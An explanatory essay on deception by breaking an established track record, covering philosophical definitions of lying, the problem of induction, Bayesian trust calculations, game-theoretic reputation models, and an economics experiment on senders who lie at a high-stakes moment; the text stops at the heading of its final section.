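# Deception by breaking an established pattern: why observers over-trust past regularity, and what follows for detecting deceit

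## What it means to deceive by breaking a pattern

Deception by breaking a pattern means behaving as others have come to expect, then acting differently when doing so brings the most benefit. For example, a man borrows £20 from a colleague every month or so and always returns it by Friday. After the tenth loan he asks for £2,000, gets it, and leaves town without repaying it. His colleague wrongly expected him to repay it because he had repaid the earlier loans. Those repayments were real, and the man need not have said anything false.

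An agent can be a person, a firm, an army or a computer program. Its track record is its observed past behaviour, which observers use to predict its next act. A departure is an act that breaks the pattern in the track record, and a key moment is an occasion when much more is at stake than usual. A strategic agent knows that others are predicting its acts and chooses them partly to influence those predictions. The base rate of an event is how often it happens in a population or a history, before considering evidence about the present case. For example, if one borrower in a hundred absconds, the base rate of absconding is 1 per cent.

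The borrower deceives without necessarily lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. To deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Deceiving therefore needs no statement, as in Immanuel Kant's example of someone who packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. A true statement can also deceive. If a woman went out with her ex last night and her boyfriend asks whether she has seen him this week, she can mislead her boyfriend by answering, truthfully, that her ex has had mononucleosis for a fortnight. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but deception requires that someone form a false belief. So if the borrower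 planned from the start to take the £2,000, he was deceiving his colleague during the months of repayment, as the colleague came to trust him to repay, and he collected when he broke the pattern.

### How a record comes to mislead

Some deceivers, like the planning borrower, build a good record on purpose so that they can later exploit the trust it earns. His case fits a refined definition of deception that the philosopher James Edwin Mahon proposed in 2007, in which the deceiver brings about evidence and the victim forms or keeps a false belief because of it. Oddly, the evidence in this case is genuine, since the borrower really did make all ten repayments.

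In conditioning, by contrast, the deceiver repeats a harmless event until the observer stops reacting to it. If a thief trips a warehouse alarm every night for two weeks and takes nothing, the guard will probably have stopped getting up by the third week. Whether this counts as deceiving the guard depends on what the guard thinks. A guard who concludes that the sensor is faulty has a false belief, while one who has merely stopped noticing the alarm only fails to acquire a true one. The philosophers Chisholm and Feehan called the second case negative deception and counted it as deception, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives the reply that keeping people in ignorance is not the same as deceiving them.

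In other cases, someone exploits a pattern that was never meant to mislead. An accountant leaves work at six every evening for eight years to catch her train. One night she stays behind, knowing that everyone will assume she has gone, and copies the client files. She did not produce those eight years of evidence in order to mislead anyone, so a definition like Mahon's fits her case badly. Her case does fit a broader definition, which counts it as deception to intentionally allow another person to acquire or keep a false belief.

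These differences affect what someone can find by searching a record for warning signs. Conditioning leaves a trace that somebody could have asked about, in this case fourteen alarms with no cause. Someone who builds a record on purpose may leave signs of planning, though probably outside the acts that make up the record. The accountant's record contains no sign of bad intent because she had none during those eight years.

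### The problem of induction

Inference from past to future has a gap even when there is no deceiver. The Scottish philosopher David Hume illustrated it with bread in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748). People who have been nourished by bread before expect bread of the same look and feel to nourish them tomorrow, and Hume asked what argument justifies this inference. A strict proof cannot justify it, because the course of nature might change without any contradiction. For example, one can conceive of something that looks exactly like snow but tastes of salt. An argument from experience cannot justify it either, because every such argument already assumes "that the future will be conformable to the past", which is the point at issue. Hume thought only a fool or a madman would dispute the authority of experience, but he claimed that this authority does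 not come from reasoning.

Bertrand Russell returned to the problem in *On Induction*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), with the example of a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Repetition causes expectations in chickens and people alike, but Russell asked separately whether it gives reasonable grounds for them. He answered with a principle that experience can neither prove nor refute. It holds that the more often A has occurred with B, and never without it, the more probable it is that the next A will occur with B. With enough cases, the probability approaches certainty but never reaches it.

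He added that probability is always relative to certain data. Someone who has seen a great many white swans and no others can reasonably argue that all swans are probably white, and the discovery of black swans does not show that the argument was bad. Someone who also knows that colour varies a good deal within many species should be less confident. Similarly, being deceived is not by itself evidence of bad reasoning, and the colleague who lost £2,000 may have judged well on what he knew.

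Russell also observed that science tries to replace rules that have exceptions with rules that have none. "Unsupported bodies in air fall" fails for balloons, while the laws of motion and gravitation account for both balloons and stones. The same approach works for the chicken's mistake. "The man brings food" fails on the day he kills the chicken. "The man does whatever makes the chicken most useful to him" covers both the feeding and the killing, and a chicken that knew this rule would have had reason to worry as it got fatter. Much of what looks like a sudden change in an agent's behavior may come from the same motive in a new situation.

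### Predicting an agent that knows it has an audience

The farmer, however, feeds the chicken to fatten it, not to fool it, and would do so even if chickens expected nothing. The bread and swan examples involve no intent at all. A strategic agent, by contrast, produces part of the record to influence what the observer expects. Ten repayments may come from honesty or from a plan to gain trust before defaulting, and counting them does not show which.

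The agent can also use the observer's rule of inference. If people in the office know that the colleague makes large loans only to those who have repaid ten small ones, a would-be thief knows to repay ten small loans first. A swan's colour, by contrast, does not depend on how a naturalist reasons about it. The agent also chooses when to break the pattern. It has most reason to do so at a key moment, which is usually when the record is thinnest, since ten loans of £20 include no loan of £2,000. An observer who makes the stationarity assumption, that an agent acts with the same probabilities at every moment whatever the history or the stakes, will apply the repayment rate from the small loans to the large one.

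Induction is still useful for predicting people. But the observer also knows that this agent may gain from looking predictable, and has to take that into account when estimating the probability of the next act, just as the prediction about swans had to take into account that their colouring varies.

### What a clean record is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. In its odds form it reads:

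posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the probabilities of two hypotheses, so if one is nine times as probable as the other, the odds are 9 to 1. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is under one hypothesis as under the other. The rule is often used to compare a hypothesis with its negation, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) also gives a general form for any two rival hypotheses. That form suits this case better because "not honest" covers very different sorts of people.

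Suppose, with invented figures, that of every 100 people who ask to borrow £20, 90 are honest and always repay. Nine are careless and repay any given loan with probability 0.7. One is a patient deceiver who repays every small loan in order to get a large one. A borrower now repays ten loans in a row. A careless person would do that with probability 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 0.028. The likelihood ratio of honest to careless is therefore about 35, which raises the odds from 10 to 1 to about 354 to 1. The odds of honest to deceiver stay at the base-rate odds of 90 to 1, because both would repay all ten loans with probability 1, giving a likelihood ratio of 1.

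| Type of borrower | Before any loan | After ten repayments | After the request for £2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 98.6% | 89.8% |
| Careless | 9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Patient deceiver | 1% | 1.1% | 10.0% |

The colleague is right to think better of the borrower after ten repayments, because they are good evidence against carelessness. But they also slightly raise the probability of deceit, because the deceiver is among those left once most of the careless have dropped out. A longer record would not help distinguish an honest borrower from a patient deceiver, since both are equally likely to make each repayment and the likelihood ratio is therefore 1. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains a logarithmic version of the rule, in which one adds the logarithms of the likelihood ratios instead of multiplying the ratios. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the hundredth repayment, like the first,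 adds nothing to the comparison.

The likelihood ratio is 1 only if a deceiver would have behaved just as an honest person would, and many would not. Suppose the borrower once spent an afternoon alone with an open cash box. If half of all deceivers would have emptied it and no honest person would have, the fact that he left it alone favours honesty by 2 to 1. A record is evidence about deceit to the extent that it includes occasions when a deceiver would have gained by breaking the pattern.

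The last column of the table takes the request itself into account. If one in ten of the honest and careless borrowers ever asks for £2,000, and every deceiver does, then a deceiver is ten times as likely to make the request, and the odds of honest against deceiver fall from 90:1 to 9:1. Looking only at the tenfold ratio and ignoring the base rate would lead to too much suspicion, because nine in ten of these requests still come from people who will pay the money back.

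### Reasonable trust and over-trust

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier uses an anecdote about Kant's neighbours, who treated his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they relied on his habits and not on his good will towards them. For Baier, to trust someone is to depend on their good will, and so to accept being vulnerable to ill will that is possible but not expected. Such trust is reasonable when one has good grounds for confidence in the other's good will, or at least no good grounds for expecting the opposite. A deceiver can exploit either trust or mere reliance. The accountant's colleagues relied on her timetable much as the neighbours relied on Kant's, while the lender counted on the borrower's good faith, and Baier notes that trust of that sort always invites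 confidence tricksters.

Philosophers disagree about what separates trust from reliance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes Paul Faulkner's proposal to recognise two kinds of trust. Predictive trust is relying on someone and believing they will do what they are relied on to do, and affective trust adds the expectation that they ought to do it. Predictive trust can be measurably too high or too low. An observer over-trusts when they give the pattern a higher probability of continuing than the agent's incentives and the available evidence support. Trust can be very high and still reasonable if the incentives and evidence support it. On the figures above, a lender who still puts repayment at 99 per cent after the request for £2,000 over-trusts, while one who puts it at 90 per cent does not, even if the money never comes back.

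The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes justified trust, which is rational on the evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone who is in fact trustworthy. Trust can be justified even if the person turns out to be untrustworthy, so a betrayal is only weak evidence of over-trust. An unbroken run of good behaviour does not rule out over-trust either, since a lender who was far too sure of being repaid may have been lucky. Detecting over-trust requires either comparing people's confidence with outcomes across many cases or separately estimating how much confidence the evidence supported at the time.

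There are still reasons to expect some over-trust. One is truth bias, the tendency to judge messages honest more often than the evidence warrants. Another may be the effect of trust on how people treat evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports the view that trust narrows people's vision and makes them resist evidence against those they trust, as a sister might resist evidence that her brother had harmed someone. Russell Hardin, by contrast, described the rational truster as someone who roughly estimates another's trustworthiness and corrects the estimate as evidence comes in. If trust does make people resist evidence, those best placed to notice a change in an agent may be among the slowest to accept it.

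Over-trust means overestimating how likely someone is to be trustworthy, so a person can act trustingly without over-trusting. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car in the hope of encouraging responsibility, even though they believe the teenager may well abuse the privilege. Their estimate of the risk may be accurate. Distrust can also do harm, by dishonouring people who deserved better and cutting us off from what they know. A lender who turned away everyone asking for £2,000 would refuse about nine honest borrowers for each deceiver.

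Checking up on people is one remedy, but past some point it replaces trust. If one person trusts another to drive straight home but secretly follows the car the whole way, it is hard to say that any trust remains. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with a parent who buys extra insurance before handing over the keys, which limits the possible loss without reducing the trust. Similarly, the colleague could have secured the £2,000 loan against the borrower's car.

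## Formal models of when a good record is spent

The borrower who vanished with £2,000 had first repaid ten small loans. He could have kept the first £20, or gone on repaying until he could ask for £5,000. Economists and political scientists have modelled this choice mathematically to work out how long a deceiver benefits from behaving well and what an observer can infer in the meantime. In most of these models, the observer reasons correctly but still sometimes loses. Systematic over-trust appears only in a smaller group of models, where the observer makes one specific mistake.

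### An enemy who tells the truth

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. Only actions can communicate reliability in this setting, so an adviser, whether friend or enemy, becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, explain that an enemy therefore has reason to behave like a friend to improve his later opportunities, and that the partnership lasts until someone exploits the trust that has built up.

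In a hypothetical example, an adviser secretly gains whatever his client loses and loses whatever the client gains, and the client will ignore him for good after one lie. This week's decision is worth £1,000, and next week's, which is the last, is worth £10,000. If the adviser lies now, he wins £1,000 and nothing afterwards. If he tells the truth now, he loses £1,000 but can win £10,000 by lying next week, for a net gain of £9,000. If next week's decision were also worth only £1,000, telling the truth and then lying would gain him nothing overall, so he would lie immediately. He lies when the gain from lying today instead of telling the truth is greater than the value to him of the client's continued trust.

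The client's trust can also become more valuable to an enemy adviser even when the stakes stay the same. *Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024) describes Sobel's model, in which the adviser sends one of two messages and the client then chooses an action from a continuous range. A doubtful client can therefore follow the advice only partly, so a lie does the most damage when he follows it fully. The client also benefits from the enemy's good information until the enemy lies. Sobel offers the theory as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts.

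Formal models of reputation go back to *Reputation and Imperfect Information* by Kreps and Wilson (1982). In their main example, a chain store faces a series of potential rivals, each in a different market. Fighting a rival costs the store more than giving way, but a reputation for fighting might keep later rivals out. Reinhard Selten had shown that no such reputation can form if everyone knows the store's payoffs and the number of markets. In the last market, the store has no later rivals to deter, so it would give way, and the rival enters. Fighting in the second-to-last market therefore can't keep the last rival out, so the store would give way there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier market.

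Kreps and Wilson added a small chance, as the rivals see it, that the store enjoys fighting. Suppose the rivals put this chance at 10 per cent, and each gains half a unit by entering if the store gives way and loses half a unit if it fights. All but the last three rivals then stay out, however many markets there are, because even a store that hates fighting would fight to keep later rivals unsure. Game theorists call this kind of hidden characteristic the player's type. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013), a survey of the field, describes building, maintaining and milking a reputation as ways of manipulating others' beliefs about one's type.

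Salonen and Wiberg analyze a closely related game that includes a betrayal. A board must fill a post, such as the chairmanship of a trade union club, in each of five terms. A safe candidate gives the board 0.5 units of benefit per term. A more efficient candidate gives it 1 if he follows the board's policy and 0 if he follows his own. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he is loyal, meaning he prefers its policy. If he is disloyal, he earns 3 from his own policy and 2 from the board's while in office, and 1 and 0 respectively while out of office.

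For a single term, the board would pick the safe candidate, because a one-in-three chance of 1 is worth less than the safe candidate's 0.5. Over five terms, it picks the efficient candidate at the start, because even a disloyal chairman behaves well for the first three terms. In the fourth, he switches to his own policy with probability one half, and in the fifth he does so for certain. Betrayal in the fourth term gives him 3, then 1 out of office, for a total of 4. Good behaviour gives him 2, then an even chance of reappointment, which is worth another 2 on average, so the total is also 4. In the third term, betrayal would give him 3, 1 and 1, for a total of 5, while waiting gives him 2 and then 4, for a total of 6.

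### Using a surprise or saving it

Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, studied the same choice for governments at war or on bad terms. His examples of resources for surprise include double agents, cracked codes and sudden changes in standard operating procedures. Using such a resource usually risks revealing it, so a government has to decide whether to use it now or save it for a more important event. A good track record is also such a resource, and breaking the pattern uses it up.

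Axelrod illustrated the problem with a die game in which each roll sets the stake. The player can use his resource, which earns him twice the roll in dollars and ends the game, or he can pay the amount rolled and roll again. The charge for waiting represents the losses from keeping the resource in reserve, as when a double agent has to go on passing true information. The table splits the value of each possible rule for when to use the resource into two parts.

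| Rule | Average payoff from use | Average total cost of waiting | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it on any roll | $7.00 | $0.00 | $7.00 |
| Wait for 2 or more | $8.00 | $0.20 | $7.80 |
| Wait for 3 or more | $9.00 | $0.75 | $8.25 |
| Wait for 4 or more | $10.00 | $2.00 | $8.00 |
| Wait for 5 or more | $11.00 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| Wait for 6 | $12.00 | $15.00 | −$3.00 |

The player does best to wait for a 3 or more. If he holds out for a 6, he needs six rolls on average, and the five he lets pass cost him an average of $3 each. The best rule has a threshold because a higher roll makes acting more attractive and waiting more expensive. With a roll of r, the player can take $2r now, or pay $r and continue a game worth $8.25. He should therefore act when 3r is at least 8.25, which means r must be at least 2.75. Axelrod proved that a threshold rule is optimal for his model, though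 not for a broader class of models.

The more waiting costs, the lower the roll the player should accept. If waiting were free, he should wait for a 6 and expect $12. If it cost twice the roll he declined, he should accept a 2 or higher and expect $7.60.

The risk of losing the resource matters too, and Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, put it into an equation. They had in mind a state that knows of a flaw in a rival's computers. The resource has a persistence P, the probability that it survives another period if its owner leaves it alone, and a stealth S, the probability that it survives if its owner uses it. If q is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold, G the average stake on those occasions and w the discount on next year's gains, the value V of the resource satisfies

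V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

The owner should use the resource when the stake s is at least w(P − S)V, the future value that using it puts at risk. Axelrod and Iliev work through a case where w is 0.9 and stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. When stealth (S) is half of persistence (P), the best threshold rises from 1 at a persistence of 0.1 to 4 at a persistence of 1. Higher stealth lowers the threshold. With persistence at 0.8, it drops from 3 to 1 as stealth goes from 0.1 to 0.8. Rare but very large stakes favour waiting. If the six stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with persistence at 0.8 and stealth at 0.4, the best threshold under their formula is the fourth-lowest stake, 8, rather than the third-lowest, as it was with stakes of 1 to 6.

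For a deceiver with a good record, persistence is the chance that others will still trust him next year. It is low if he may soon move away or if someone is about to look into his past, and then he should act soon, even for a small gain. Stealth is the chance that they would still trust him after he breaks the pattern. It was high for the accountant who copied client files one evening and zero for the absconding borrower. Axelrod also noted that where the risk of losing a resource builds up by the year, more of it builds up between important events in peacetime, because they are further apart. Expecting a long peace is then a reason to use the resource on less important events.

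Suppose a deceiver acts only when the stakes reach 5 on a scale of 1 to 6. On forty occasions with stakes of 4 or less, he behaves just as an honest person would, so these occasions, like the borrower's small repayments, don't change the odds of deceit. An observer who makes the stationarity assumption will still feel almost certain about the next act, whatever its stakes. Restraint at a stake of 5 would be evidence of honesty because it rules out a threshold of 5 or lower, but the threshold could still be 6. Axelrod concluded that leaders may be overconfident in their ability to predict opponents "just when the stakes get large". He added that better technology for observing others may increase the scope for surprise and deception.

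The stakes depend on what the particular resource can achieve. In Axelrod's example, the stakes are low for a means of surprise in tank warfare when the battle is fought mainly in the air. An observer trying to identify when an agent might break its pattern therefore needs to know what the agent could gain by doing so, as well as how important the occasion is to everyone else. The sociologist Erving Goffman had written that when the stakes are high enough, one might think nothing deserves trust. Axelrod replied that even then people have to trust something.

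In the die game, nobody learns anything from a quiet period, but a real target may grow more or less suspicious during one. Bils and colleagues model a spy who may or may not be able to read a target's behaviour. They open with the example of the tennis player Andre Agassi, who had learned to read an opponent's serve. Agassi found returning the serve easier than hiding that he could read it, and he ignored the information for most of the match to save it for a point that could decide the match.

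In their game, the target prefers to act on its own information but sometimes disguises it in case the spy is watching. Each time the spy does nothing unusual, the target becomes less suspicious and behaves more openly, which makes the next opportunity more tempting. A watching spy strikes with some probability in every round, and with certainty once suspicion has fallen low enough. For example, suppose the target initially sees a 50 per cent chance that the spy is watching, and loses a tenth as much by disguising its information as it would gain by turning a perfect guess by the spy into a complete miss. Their equations then imply that a watching spy strikes by the seventh round at the latest.

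In the spying game, silence is evidence of innocence because every round offers the same prize, so a watching spy would sometimes have taken it by now. Silence on the forty low-stakes occasions is no evidence at all, since a deceiver who is waiting for a bigger prize has no reason to take the small ones.

### Why rational observers are not fooled on average

A board can be betrayed by a disloyal chairman without having made any error. Suppose 300 boards each hire a chairman, of whom 100 are loyal and 200 are disloyal. All 300 behave well for three terms. In the fourth, half of the disloyal chairmen betray their boards by pursuing their own policy, which leaves 100 loyal and 100 disloyal chairmen who have behaved well in every term. A board that knows these figures and has seen four good terms will put the chance that its chairman is loyal at one half. If it reappoints the chairman, it will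 be betrayed half the time, as it expected.

This holds generally for observers who know the other side's strategy and apply Bayes' rule. They need not know which type they face, only what each type would do at each point, including when a deceiver would strike. When they put the chance of good behaviour at 80 per cent, good behaviour follows 80 per cent of the time. So although they sometimes lose by trusting, they do not over-trust. Trusting even benefits the boards, each of which can expect about 4.17 units of benefit over five terms from the arrangement, against 2.5 from the safe candidate.

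Such observers cannot keep making the opposite error either. Mailath and Samuelson consider a firm that customers expect to do poor work, though they see a small chance that it always does good work. If the firm does good work every time, each customer who expected otherwise is surprised, and each surprise raises the probability that the firm always does good work by a definite amount. After a limited number of surprises, customers must start to expect good work.

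*Towards a Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2005) criticizes the earlier literature on reputation because the people who draw inferences in it understand their opponent's strategy perfectly, so nobody can deceive them. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) uses a broader definition, under which a receiver with accurate beliefs can still be deceived if the sender has information that the receiver lacks. By that definition, a disloyal chairman may deceive a board that has the odds exactly right. But a model of over-trust, in which observers place too much trust in good records across many cases, needs a further assumption about how they reason.

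### Right about the average, wrong about the moment

In Ettinger and Jehiel's model, observers know accurately how each type of person behaves on average over a group of situations, but not how that behaviour varies within the group. They therefore treat the average as if it applied to every situation in the group.

Eye contact is their everyday example. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 per cent of people are straightforward and like to look others in the eye, and the rest are manipulative and slightly dislike it. In one encounter in five the observer has a favour to grant, and then the manipulative look people in the eye as well. They do so, in other words, in 20 per cent of their encounters. An observer who knows these averages and meets a steady gaze works out the probability that the person is straightforward as

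0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.88

That would be correct for a gaze picked at random from all encounters. But everybody looks the observer in the eye when there is a favour to grant, so the gaze then carries no information and the correct probability is still 0.6. An observer who grants favours at 80 per cent confidence will wrongly grant this one. The trick works only while encounters involving a favour are rare. If they made up half of all encounters, the same formula would give 0.75, and the observer would refuse because this is below the 80 per cent threshold.

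A two-round game in the same paper illustrates the mistake using a record of past acts. Its two players, Row and Column, move at the same time, and Column pays Row the amount in the table.

| Row plays | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 3 |
| Down | 0 | 7 |
| Bottom | 5.5 | 0 |

Column can limit his average loss to 35/9 per round, or about 7.8 over two rounds, by mixing Left and Right in the proportions 4 to 5, whatever Row does. A fully rational Column would never expect to lose more than that. Ettinger and Jehiel assume instead that Column knows only how often each kind of Row player plays Up on average. Half of the Row players are unsophisticated and always play Up. The other half are rational and play Up in the first round and Down in the second. Column knows that the first kind always plays Up and the second kind does so half the time, but not that the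 second kind plays Down only in the second round.

When Column sees Up in the first round, he takes it as a sign that Row is the unsophisticated kind, who plays Up twice as often, and raises the probability of that kind from one half to two thirds. He then expects Up again with probability five sixths and plays Right, his best reply to Up. Half the time Row plays Down and collects 7. Column loses 10 on average over the two rounds, more than he could have guaranteed. The first Up was not evidence of either kind, since both kinds of Row open with it. The rational Row gave up half a unit in that round to look harmless, because Bottom would have earned 5.5 instead of 5.

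Ettinger and Jehiel present this as a formal version of the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to give too little weight to the situation when judging people by what they do. Column attributes Up to the kind of player he faces and ignores that it was played in the first of two rounds. The model shows how a deceiver could exploit people who reason this way, but whether people do so has to be tested in psychological experiments.

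*Reputation with Analogical Reasoning* (Jehiel and Samuelson, 2011) extends the idea to longer relationships, in which one long-lived player meets a succession of newcomers. The long-lived player may be a mechanical type, who acts with the same probabilities every time, or a rational type, who maximises their own payoff. The newcomers know the average behaviour of each type and see the player's whole record, but they assume that the rational type also acts with fixed probabilities. They might have learned the averages from product reviews or consumer reports, which seldom give the order in which good and bad service occurred. Given that assumption, they apply Bayes' rule correctly, so each act changes their odds between the two types by the ratio of its average frequencies under those types.

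The rational player then acts in two phases. In the first, she builds her reputation if newcomers think too little of her, or lets it fall by misbehaving if they think better of her than she needs. In the second, she manipulates it to keep newcomers as close as she can to the point where they would change their behaviour. She misbehaves when they would still trust her enough afterwards, and otherwise behaves well.

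Jehiel and Samuelson's example is a firm that can ship good or poor products to customers who place custom orders only if they expect good quality at least half the time. The mechanical type of firm ships poor products one time in ten. Suppose customers think the rational type does so 55 per cent of the time, a figure chosen here for illustration. One poor product then cuts customers' odds that the firm is the mechanical type to less than a fifth of what they were, and one good product doubles them. It takes about two and a half good products to offset a poor one, so in the manipulation phase the firm ships poor products about 29 per cent of the time. The customers' 55 per cent can be accurate as an average only if the firm shipped mostly poor products before that phase, which is why Jehiel and Samuelson find that this game must open with a spending phase.

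The customers may never find out which type of firm they are dealing with, however long the record grows, because they wrongly assume that the order of events does not matter.

In a game between a government and its taxpayers, the government can earn more by timing its audits well, without auditing more often. Taxpayers are tempted to cheat if the government audits them less than four fifths of the time. If both sides are fully rational, both act unpredictably, and the government earns 3.2 per round. Against taxpayers who make the stationarity assumption, a patient government earns close to 4. It still audits about four fifths of the time, but it audits when taxpayers are about to cheat and not when they are about to be honest. It can anticipate them because they respond predictably to how often it has audited in the past. Jehiel and Samuelson show that as players become very patient, the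 most the long-lived player can earn approaches what she would get from opponents who respond only to the frequencies in the record so far.

### Betraying more than once

The borrower betrayed his colleague once and left, but many real betrayers stay in business. Researchers have since modeled how often they can misbehave and still be trusted. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) drops the assumption that some players are good by nature. Every seller in the model would gain by cheating a buyer who trusts her, and sellers differ only in how much high effort lowers their payoff. Each buyer deals with the seller once and can see the outcomes of all her earlier deals.

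Suppose a buyer gains 1 from high effort and loses 2 from low effort, so he buys only if he thinks the chance of high effort is at least two thirds. The seller earns 1 from a sale with low effort and 1 minus her cost from a sale with high effort. If everyone knows that high effort costs her 0.6, she can average at most 0.4 per period. If buyers think her cost might be only 0.2, she can average about 0.55, according to Pei's result. She earns the difference by cheating buyers who still think her cost may be low.

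In the equilibria that Pei constructs, buyers trust the seller at first and learn about her slowly. Cheating lowers her reputation and high effort rebuilds it, until learning stops and she can gain nothing more from her secret. Her behaviour is not stationary in any equilibrium that is best for her, but the long-run proportions of high effort and cheating are fixed for every seller whose cost is neither the highest nor the lowest possible. With the payoffs above, such a seller works hard for an average of two in every three buyers and cheats the other, which is the most cheating buyers will tolerate. An observer could therefore measure very accurately how often she cheats in the long run and still not know whether she will cheat the next buyer.

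In some models, players do not repeatedly milk and rebuild their reputations. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) studies observers who can see only a limited number of recent acts. In that setting, it is never optimal for a patient player with a positive reputation to milk it and restore it later. The paper proves that in a natural class of games she can secure at least the payoff of a player committed to good behaviour, even if the observers' memories are very short.

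What observers can see matters, as well as how far back they can look. In *A reputation for honesty* by Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), a seller announces what she will do, and later customers learn only whether she kept her word. Some sellers always keep their word when they can, and others are opportunists. Sometimes a seller cannot keep a promise, as when a contractor falls ill, and customers cannot tell this apart from bad faith. If sellers are patient and usually know what they will be able to deliver, both kinds can get nearly the payoff that a binding commitment would bring. The paper also gives an example in which the seller can end up with less when customers see every past promise and action.

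### Stakes, memory and detection

| Model | Stakes | What the observer uses | After a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreps and Wilson | The same each time, with a known end | All past moves | One surrender counts as proof of weakness |
| Axelrod's die game | Vary by chance | Nothing, since the target does not react | The game ends |
| Axelrod and Iliev | Vary by chance | Nothing, since fixed odds stand in for the target's vigilance | The resource survives with probability S |
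| Bils and colleagues | The same each time | The spy's past actions | The target knows that the spy is watching |
| Jehiel and Samuelson | The same each time, with a random end | Counts of past acts | Trust falls and can recover |
| Pei | The same each time, with no end | All past outcomes | Trust falls and can recover |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | Vary with the seller's private costs | Whether the seller kept each past promise | Customers cannot tell bad faith from bad luck |

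Most of the models that treat trust most carefully hold the stakes constant. Axelrod's model lets the stakes vary but has no observer who learns. No model in the table combines large, unpredictable changes in the stakes with an observer who misreads the record, although the borrower's colleague was in something like that situation. The borrower's case also breaks Axelrod's explicit assumption that the stakes do not depend on the decision to use the resource, because the borrower raised the stakes himself by asking for £2,000. When other people control the stakes, they can sometimes keep them even. Axelrod mentions treaties with staged withdrawals designed so that no single step rewards a surprise.

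How much a record can hide depends on what the model assumes about observers' memory. In Kreps and Wilson's model, rivals never forget a surrender, so a store that gives way once loses its reputation for good. In Jehiel and Samuelson's model, newcomers can see every act in order but ignore the order when drawing conclusions. In the model by Fudenberg and colleagues, customers do not know what the seller promised, so if some promises matter far more than others, the count of kept promises can be the same whether the seller broke a trivial one or the only important one.

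In most of these models, someone notices every departure from the pattern. Axelrod and Iliev's formula also covers the case where no one does. If trust is as likely to survive a betrayal (S) as a year without one (P), the threshold w(P − S)V is zero. The deceiver then has no reason to wait for a key moment and takes every opportunity, however small, and the record still looks clean.

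## Experiments in which a truthful sender lies when it matters

In Ettinger and Jehiel's model of over-trust, observers know how often people lie on average but not when they lie. The two economists tested whether people reason this way in an experiment they ran in Paris between 2007 and 2019 and published in 2021. The 417 participants, most of them undergraduates, played a game of twenty messages, one of which mattered far more than the rest.

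### The game

Each sender stayed with the same receiver for twenty periods. In every period a computer picked 0 or 1 at random and showed it only to the sender, who then told the receiver, truthfully or not, which number it was. The receiver guessed a value from 0 to 1 and then learned the true number. The receiver lost points according to the square of the error, and a human sender gained what the receiver lost. A receiver therefore does best when the guess differs from the message by the probability that the message is a lie. This difference measures the receiver's doubt, from 0 for complete belief to 0.5 for a message treated as uninformative.

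The fifth period counted five times as much as any other. One sender in five was a computer program that always told the truth. The experimenters told receivers both of these facts, and that human senders lied half the time on average. To keep that average true, they gave each human sender nine, ten or eleven lies to use over the twenty periods. In the main version, they did not tell receivers how senders earned their points.

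### What four truths are worth

In a group of 100 senders, 20 would be programs and 80 would be human. A receiver who makes the stationarity assumption treats every human message as a coin toss between truth and lie. The chance that a human tells the truth four times in a row is then (1/2)⁴, or 1/16, so the receiver expects 5 of the 80 humans to get through four periods without lying. All 20 programs also do so, leaving 25 senders. The receiver expects half of the 5 remaining humans to lie in the fifth period, and therefore puts the chance of a lie at 2.5 in 25, or 0.10.

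Now suppose that a quarter of the human senders plan to tell the truth four times and then lie, while the other three quarters toss coins. All 20 planners tell the truth in the first four periods, as do 60/16, or 3.75, of the coin-tossers. Adding the 20 programs gives 43.75 senders with four truthful messages. In the fifth period, all the planners and half of the remaining coin-tossers lie, which makes 20 + 1.875 = 21.875 lies. The true chance of a lie is 21.875/43.75, or 0.50.

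The receiver has the average right in both cases, because the planners can use up their other lies in the last fifteen periods. The receiver is wrong only about the timing, but this loses many points. When the true chance is 0.50, a receiver with a doubt of 0.10 is off by 0.9 half the time and by 0.1 the other half, and loses 205 points on average in the fifth period. A receiver who answers 0.5 loses 125.

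On the same figures, a sender can earn more by waiting to lie. A sender who lies in the first period earns 36 points from that lie, then 25 in each of the next three periods and 125 in the fifth from a receiver who no longer believes anything, for a total of 236. If the sender waits, the four truthful messages earn only about 36 points in total, but the lie in the fifth period earns 405 from a receiver with a doubt of 0.10 and 125 from a cautious one who answers 0.5. If three in four receivers are trusting, waiting earns 371 points on average.

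Telling four truths and then lying would be rarer if all the players reasoned perfectly and expected the same of each other. In this outcome, which game theorists call the sequential equilibrium, about 14 per cent of human senders would use the tactic. Receivers would raise their doubt from 0.08 in the fourth period to 0.35 in the fifth, and a sender would earn no more by waiting than by lying earlier.

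### What senders and receivers did

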